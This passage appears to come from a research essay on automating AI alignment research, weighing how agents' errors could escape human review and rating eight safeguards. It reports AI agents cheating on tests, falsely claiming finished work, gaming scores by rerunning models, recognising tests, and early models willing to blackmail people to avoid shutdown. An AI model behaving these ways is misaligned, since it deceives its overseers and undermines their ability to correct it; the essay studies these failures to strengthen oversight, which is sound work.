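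Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) contains sharper criticism. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians have always relied on theorems they have not fully digested, such as the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to thousands of pages that no individual can fully absorb. He regards a formally verified machine proof as one more tool to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but blames mathematicians' own institutions, which have long rewarded people for the number of papers they publish.

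Nguyen's reply is strongest where a formal check exists. One can safely use a verified theorem without understanding its proof, because the theorem will still be true in a new setting. An alignment method that has passed every test on today's models may fail on the next generation, and researchers need some idea of why it works now to predict whether it will keep working. The signatories' distinction between a solution and an understanding of it therefore matters more in alignment than in mathematics. The declaration and the replies contain opinions but no measurements on whether mathematicians are talking to each other less.

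### Could AI make up for lost discussion?

It is unclear whether people spend the time AI saves them on talking to each other, as a defender of automation might expect. The scientists surveyed by Codreanu and colleagues saved almost seven hours a week by their own estimate, and put most of it back into research. That could include discussion, but it could equally mean more experiments or more time checking AI output, which they also said took substantial time. Anthropic could not tell where its employees' saved time went. More encouragingly, one employee described how a few weeks of building, scheduling meetings and revising had shrunk to a couple of hours of work with colleagues giving feedback in the room. But the Claude Code team had to organise occasions for people to work together, so saving time did not lead to more conversation on its own.

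AI may also provide a critic for people who have none. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026) describes AI as a "collaborative sounding board" that lets researchers take on bigger problems than they could alone. This seems right for a student with a busy supervisor or an independent alignment researcher with no colleagues, since even a critic that misses half of all mistakes is better than none. But if someone in a laboratory with 22 postdoctoral researchers talks to a model instead of presenting to the group, they lose many different critics and gain only one, which their colleagues also use.

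Rank may also affect whether researchers accept advice. In the neuroscience laboratory that Owen-Smith studied, a graduate student gave up a new dye after the director insisted on the old one. People might find it easier to reject advice from a machine, which has no influence over their careers. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) provides some evidence from a survey of scientists who had written a climate assessment with an AI assistant. None of them fully trusted the AI, and 31% did not trust it at all. They wrote most of the final text themselves. Even so, 31% agreed that the AI's draft had anchored their thinking, while 23% disagreed. The percentages suggest that only 13 people answered, and nobody asked them how much they would have deferred to a senior colleague's draft. An experimenter could test this by giving researchers the same flawed interpretation of a result and telling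 some that it came from an AI model and others that it came from the head of their laboratory.

### Measuring whether disagreement has declined

Showing that AI use reduces disagreement would require recording meetings before and after groups adopt agents. A company introducing a new agent could give it to a randomly chosen half of its research teams a few months before the rest, who would serve as a control group until then. Coders who did not know which teams had the agent could mark disagreements using the scheme that Paletz and colleagues applied to the Mars recordings. They could also count how often colleagues changed a presenter's conclusion, as Dunbar did.

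Counting disagreements per hour could be misleading, because researchers with agents bring more results to each meeting. Suppose one-hour meetings went like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Teams with the agent | 12 disagreements about 20 conclusions (0.6 each) | 12 disagreements about 60 conclusions (0.2 each) |
| Teams still waiting | 12 disagreements about 20 conclusions (0.6 each) | 10 disagreements about 20 conclusions (0.5 each) |

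The teams with the agent disagree as often per hour as before, but each conclusion gets a third of the scrutiny. The estimated effect of the agent is the change in those teams minus the change in the others:

(0.2 − 0.6) − (0.5 − 0.6) = −0.3 disagreements per conclusion

Even a fall like this could be harmless if the agents had already caught the mistakes that colleagues used to point out. The researchers would therefore need records of the teams' conversations with the agents as well as the recordings of the meetings. With the team heads' consent, they could also plant a few errors in the results, such as a mislabelled control, and count how many each team caught, whether a person or an agent noticed them.

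## Safeguards and the evidence for each

Less discussion between colleagues would matter little if something else caught the mistakes. In May 2026 Bowkis and colleagues argued that automated alignment research could leave serious mistakes undetected even if no agent sabotages anything. If they are right, a developer could automate this research in good faith and still release a dangerous model, because all the evidence seemed to show that it was safe.

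### How honest research could clear a dangerous model

The argument of Bowkis and colleagues has five premises:

1. Before deploying a new agent, developers need a safety assessment that is accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Producing one involves hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is systematically flawed.
3. The research and the assessment will therefore contain systematic errors that nobody detects, whether people do the work or agents trained on human judgements.
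4. These errors will be harder to find when agents do the work.
5. In most sciences later results expose such errors, but in alignment the first clear sign could be a catastrophe.

Few people would dispute the first premise. Chen and colleagues, whose agents reduced ten alignment failures, dispute the second. They argue that on tasks like theirs, researchers can use an objective benchmark to decide whether a method works. This is right about the search for a method, but someone still has to judge what a better score implies about a more capable model. Carlsmith, who is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues, accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual because it combines many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. The second premise therefore holds for the risk assessment, though perhaps not for all the work that feeds into it.

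Even that work contains many small judgements, and a commenter on Leike's *Alignment is not solved* pointed out that checking them all is impractical.

Bowkis and colleagues draw on the history of science to support the third premise. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Such cases show that experts can share a mistake for decades, but not how often alignment researchers do. Bowkis and colleagues also cite AI companies' own tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and, in 29% of samples, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished. The testers caught these cases, so the figures do not show how many errors reviewers miss.

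To find that out, someone would have to plant errors and count how many the reviewers notice. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post, describes a plan to give AI safety researchers faulty outputs without warning them, though its author now thinks the plan mostly does not work in its current form. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a contest in which one team has an agent hide errors in a set of papers and another team looks for them with agents' help. Without such figures, the third premise is plausible but not established.

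### Why agents' errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons for the fourth premise. One is optimisation pressure, which arises because developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. If an agent's drafts contain 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors but only 10% of the subtle ones, five obvious errors and 45 subtle ones remain. Training the agent on the reviewers' verdicts then teaches it to avoid the errors they catch but does little to discourage the others. Human researchers also write to satisfy reviewers, but the effect on them is much less direct. This reason is convincing because it requires only that reviewers are imperfect. Developers can weaken the effect by training agents on tasks with known answers, where approval usually matches correctness.

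Agents may also make "alien mistakes", which people would not think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming under the file name "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers can look for this once they know about it, but a model might also recognise a test from its writing style, which a reviewer would probably not check.

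Most of the errors that researchers have documented so far resemble human ones. Claude Fable 5 copied an incomplete list of experiments into the program that was supposed to check it, and GPT-6 Astra set an output limit too low. A tired person could have made either mistake. But this is only weak evidence against mistakes unlike human ones, because reviewers would be least likely to document those.

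We have better evidence that agents' errors will be correlated, since models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer. Human alignment researchers also share assumptions, so agents differ from them only in degree. The volume of research adds to the problem by making the connections between results harder to trace and leaving reviewers less time for each result.

Developers could limit the amount of research that people have to check. Bowkis and colleagues propose having agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which people could check properly. The developers would score the studies by how well another agent could predict the original conclusions from them. But if the original conclusions share an error, studies that score perfectly will probably contain it too.

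The remaining reason is that agents might rely on arguments no person can follow. Leike answers that people can understand the work of agents that are only as good at research as people are. This answer is good for the first research agents but weaker for their successors. In the 2026 interview *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, Irving expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence, after which people can no longer reliably judge and correct their work. A proof checker could confirm the Unique Games proof before people understood it, but no such program exists for safety assessments.

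### Whether later research would correct the errors

Bowkis and colleagues accept that science has usually recovered from its mistakes, because when researchers build on a false idea, something eventually fails. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, explains that this might not work for alignment, because direct feedback is often unsafe. For example, giving a drug to a patient shows directly what it does but may kill them, while testing it in a Petri dish is safe but may not show how it would affect a patient.

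Developers of AI capabilities can move gradually from simulated tasks to real ones. Griffin's example is an AI system that learns to make money first with a virtual trading account, then with a real one, and finally by running a company. Each step gives more direct feedback at a higher but tolerable cost. Alignment researchers cannot release a misaligned superintelligence, observe the damage and try again.

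Carlsmith hopes commercial incentives will help, because companies that want to automate biology or business strategy also have to evaluate fuzzy work. Griffin's argument limits this hope, since a company with a bad strategy eventually loses money and can see that the strategy failed.

Defenders can also reply that AI has improved continuously so far, as a reader of Griffin's note observed. If that continues, an error may appear in a model too weak to do irreparable harm. Leike's essay gives an example. In 2025, most of the early models that developers had trained heavily by reinforcement learning were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic made some training data to address this, and the behaviour fell to almost zero from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

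Bowkis and colleagues agree that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions or do something obviously deceptive. The disagreement is therefore about the first model that can hide its misalignment well. If that model can do only limited damage, developers will have a chance to learn from the mistake.

Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents must learn to do hard-to-supervise tasks well the first time, and they discuss two ways to teach them. The first is to train agents on a related task with known answers, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that the skill carries over to designing new tests. This training will not help if the existing tests do not measure honesty. The second is scalable oversight, in which people get help judging work that they could not judge alone, for instance by splitting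 a question into easier ones. Existing methods assume that the partial answers are easy to combine, which is not true when the answers are probabilities that depend on one another.

Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of Bowkis's co-authors, have since helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that is investing heavily in automated alignment research. It plans to screen ideas with both theory and experiments, so that a false result has to get past both. Its founders are still not confident that automation will work in time, even if the agents are not scheming.

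### Ten papers with one assumption

Combining individually sound results can also introduce errors. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a new agent is not scheming. They give no numbers, but a simple calculation shows how much a shared assumption can matter.

Suppose a model is at first as likely to be dangerous as safe. A safe model passes the test in every paper, and a dangerous one passes each test half the time. If the tests are independent, a dangerous model passes all ten with a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a model is dangerous although it has passed all ten is

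0.5¹⁰ / (1 + 0.5¹⁰) ≈ 0.1%

Now suppose that all ten papers rely on the same assumption, and that there is a 10% chance it is false. If it is false, a dangerous model passes every test. The probability that a dangerous model passes all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.101, and the remaining risk is

0.101 / (1 + 0.101) ≈ 9%

The risk is about 9%, more than 90 times the first estimate. Another 90 papers with the same assumption would hardly reduce it, because they cannot bring it below 0.1 / 1.1, which is also about 9%. Developers would gain far more from one good study that lowered the chance that the assumption is false from 10% to 1%, because the risk would then fall to about 1.1%.

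In practice they may not know what the papers have in common. All ten might assume, for example, that a model's behaviour comes from a character it has learned to play. If the model also had goals of its own, all ten could be wrong for the same reason. Several results can be linked as a group even when no two of them are linked. If someone tosses two fair coins, the first result, the second result and whether the coins match are independent in pairs, but any two of them determine the third.

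New abilities can also suddenly link the failures of separate papers. If a new agent learned to steer its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would be wrong at the same time.

Safety engineers sometimes draw Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues think such techniques may help, though a diagram can include only the links someone has thought of. They also suggest testing agents on sets of related events whose outcomes researchers already know, to see whether the agents combine the evidence correctly.

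### Eight safeguards and their ratings

Each safeguard in the table is based on a practice that scientists use to find or prevent mistakes. The ratings are based on the trials and tests of AI agents described so far. "Tested" means the safeguard has exposed bad results in research by agents. "Partly tested" means agents have used only part of it, or the evidence comes from a different kind of task. "Untested" means the support comes from studies of people.

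| Safeguard | Laboratory practice | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions and methods fixed before results | Comparing a result with what one expected | Partly tested |
| A record of surprises that a person must review | Following up unexpected findings | Untested |
| Logs of beliefs and failed attempts | Revising a hypothesis step by step as results come in | Partly tested |
| Altered-data checks | Running controls and suspecting the method | Partly tested |
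| Held-out tests | Repeating a finding under new conditions | Tested |
| Different models and assigned directions | Working with people of different backgrounds | Partly tested |
| Meetings where people question agents' inferences | Challenging a colleague's conclusion | Untested |
| Some research kept in human hands | Learning a skill by doing the work | Untested |

### Fixed predictions and a record of surprises

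Dunbar asked scientists for their predictions before each meeting. An agent could similarly write down, before an experiment, the result it expects, how many times it will run the experiment and how it will analyse the data. Anyone could then compare the plan with what the agent did. This comparison would have exposed Claude Fable 5's missing runs.

Anthropic's August trial used part of this safeguard, since agents had to commit to a description of each method before they saw its score. Chen and colleagues did not ask for predictions, and they ran no comparison without the descriptions, so nobody knows how much the descriptions helped. The descriptions did not stop agents from rerunning the same model in the hope of a better score, which accounted for 26 of the 39 cases that a monitor flagged as cheating. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". To prevent this, the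 plan would also have to set the number of runs.

Writing a prediction takes little effort, but an agent can make one so vague that no result contradicts it. Asking for a range of values would help. A plan can also discourage useful detours, such as the stray question that led Betley to emergent misalignment. Agents should be free to explore, as long as they label what they find as exploratory and replicate it on new data.

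If predictions are on file, a program can list every result that differed from its prediction, whether or not the agent thought it worth mentioning. A person would then have to follow up each surprise or write down a reason for not doing so. None of the trials included such a rule. The best support for it comes from Dunbar's simulated gene laboratory, where students who tried to explain the surprising results tended to find the right mechanism.

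The main drawback is the time reviewers need. Suppose agents produce 100 results a day and, as in the three laboratories that Fugelsang and colleagues studied, 53% contradict the prediction. At ten minutes each, reviewing those 53 results would take almost nine hours. But only 84 of the 417 results in those laboratories were surprises that recurred in a later experiment. If agents first repeated each surprising experiment with some change to the set-up, and reviewers looked only at the surprises that recurred, the review would take about three and a half hours.

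Reviewers with a long list may start to approve items without thinking. The list also contains only results that differ from somebody's prediction. Nobody had made a prediction about how often ChatGPT would mention goblins, so that anomaly would not have appeared on it.

### Logs of beliefs and failed attempts

Ríos-García and colleagues found that agents often gathered evidence and never used it, but they tested only simple scaffolds. Takahara and Mizoguchi (2026), in *Toward Auditable AI Scientists*, describe a scaffold designed for this problem, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, which appeared in July. It works as follows:

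- The agent registers each hypothesis with an observation that would test it and a probability that the hypothesis is true.
- After a test, the agent attaches the evidence and states a new probability with its reasons. For evidence from calculations or analysis, the program accepts the change only if the agent certifies that the test was sound.
- The agent can declare a hypothesis supported only at a probability of 0.8 or more, and refuted only at 0.2 or less. It can shelve a hypothesis it cannot test further, but must give a reason.
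- Nobody can delete or overwrite an entry, so refuted hypotheses stay on record.

Takahara and Mizoguchi tried the protocol on three questions about which crystal structures a fixed computer model of atomic forces favours, and why. In one run the agent gave a textbook explanation a probability of 0.50, then lowered it to 0.14 after seeing the evidence. A refined version started at 0.58 and fell to 0.18. The agent then looked elsewhere and found an exception that became part of its final rule. A published paper would probably have left out both failed explanations.

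They also compared the protocol with an ordinary planning agent built on the same model, GPT-5.5, in three runs each. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, a belief update followed the evidence 78% of the time. Part of this difference arises because only the protocol supplies a tool for recording beliefs. Takahara and Mizoguchi did not measure whether the protocol led to more accurate answers.

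The agent also certifies its own evidence, so it can approve a bad test. Across the three questions, the evidence never overturned a hypothesis that started with a probability above 0.7. These hypotheses may all have deserved their probabilities, or the agent may not have tested them hard enough. Hypotheses the agent formed by merging earlier ones started at 0.81 on average, already above the threshold for "supported". The same evidence could therefore count once for the original hypotheses and again for the merged one.

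A second agent or a person could review the evidence, as Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest. With 10 to 20 hypotheses per question, a person could read the whole register, starting with the hypotheses the agent was confident about from the beginning.

The protocol also depends on a capable model. GPT-5.4-mini left 36% of its hypotheses unresolved. In one of three runs, GPT-4.1 proposed three hypotheses and ran calculations but never attached the results to any of them. Today's best models are stronger than all three that Takahara and Mizoguchi tried, so this mainly affects developers who want to save money by using small models.

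### Altered data and held-out tests

An altered-data check exposes conclusions that do not depend on the evidence. Zhang and Li showed that it works on biology questions, where they knew what answer each edited file should lead to. On a new alignment question, somebody would have to decide how the edit should change the answer, which can be difficult. The check is most useful when the expected change is obvious, such as after swapping the labels on two models' transcripts.

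Each check requires repeating an analysis, so a developer might apply it to a random sample of results and to the ones that matter most. The altered results must stay out of the files that agents share, or other agents may build on them. Reviewers need to read the agent's explanation, because an unchanged conclusion is sometimes defensible.

Held-out tests have the best record of the eight safeguards. In both of Anthropic's trials, they revealed the failure of methods that would otherwise have looked successful.

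Some held-out tests are more demanding than others. For prompt injection, Chen and colleagues tested the final methods on a model that used software tools, which was a new kind of task. For power seeking, they used new games from the same collection the agents had worked with. A good result on a new kind of task is stronger evidence that the method will work elsewhere.

A held-out test also stops providing independent evidence once researchers use it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used their held-out benchmarks to choose which methods to examine further, and kept the Petri conversations as the final test. Developers therefore have to keep making new tests, and people have to check that each one measures what it should. Even a new test gives no protection if it shares an assumption with the old ones. For example, a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test could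 pass them all.

### Different models and assigned directions

Developers can follow Dunbar's advice about mixing backgrounds by varying the agents' model or their assignment. Resolution plans to give models tools for checking their work against a model from another family. This is cheap, but measured correlations between models' errors suggest that it will catch fewer mistakes than an equally accurate, independent person would. If the second model is weaker, some of its objections will also waste time.

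Varied directions seemed to raise agents' scores in Anthropic's April trial but not in the August trial. Neither trial measured whether varied directions helped a team find its errors, which is the purpose of a safeguard.

The calculation with ten papers suggests a more specific use. A developer could ask one team to assume that a widely shared belief is false and look for an experiment that would show it, instead of giving agents different methods to try. The team would often find nothing, and its computing time would produce no new method. Since agents tend to drift towards similar methods, the developer would also have to make sure the team kept to its assignment.

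### Meetings where people question the agents

In the moth laboratory that Owen-Smith studied, the director checked people's work mainly by questioning them at meetings. A group that uses agents could likewise hold a weekly meeting where an agent presents a result and several people ask what else could explain it.

There is little evidence on whether this works with agents. Even among people, the recordings do not show that more disagreement leads to better conclusions. Bowkis and colleagues propose an experiment that could help. Non-experts would work with agents on research problems whose solutions appeared after the model's training data ended. The experimenters would vary how the teams review the work and count how often each arrangement leads to the correct result.

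Agents can produce a hundred methods in the time that people need to discuss one, so people would have to reserve meetings for the results on which a safety assessment depends most. Objections would also have to come from people who actually have doubts, because assigned devil's advocates improved other people's thinking less than sincere dissenters did.

Questioning an agent also differs from questioning a colleague, because a sycophantic model might abandon a correct conclusion as soon as a senior researcher seemed to doubt it. Recording the agent's conclusion and reasons before the meeting would at least let researchers see if this happened.

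Another difference, according to the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen, is that scientists can trust results they have not checked because they can hold one another responsible, whereas nobody can hold an AI agent responsible in this way. *We cannot safely automate value alignment evaluation* summarises this argument and replies that trust needs only stable behaviour and errors that people can find and correct. If so, questioning an agent helps its supervisors mainly by exposing those errors, because the agent has no reputation to protect.

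People also need to meet each other. Resolution wants its researchers in one building because it expects progress in one area to fill gaps in another. If superintelligence arrives in three years, separate organisations that exchange ideas every six months will have six chances to learn from each other, compared with about 150 if they meet weekly.

### Research kept in human hands

Doing some research themselves would help reviewers keep their skills, and some of Anthropic's engineers practise without Claude for this reason. People can also check the agents' work by repeating a random sample of the agents' projects without seeing their results.

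Such a sample would reveal common errors but could easily miss rare ones. If 10% of the agents' projects contain a serious error and people repeat 20 projects, the sample has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of including at least one faulty project. If only 1% are faulty, the chance is 18%. People would also have to get the right answer themselves, and they may not if they share the agents' assumptions.

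Researchers lose a lot by working without AI. When Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025, managers of alignment research said in Leike's informal poll that they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. The models have improved a good deal since, so the loss is probably larger now. A developer could reduce it by letting people use agents to write code but having them choose the experiments and interpret the results themselves. The check would then be less independent, because a mistake in the agents' code could affect both versions of a project.

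A developer under pressure to move faster may also be tempted to give people the least important projects. That work would maintain their general skills but would not check the results used to decide whether to deploy the next agent.
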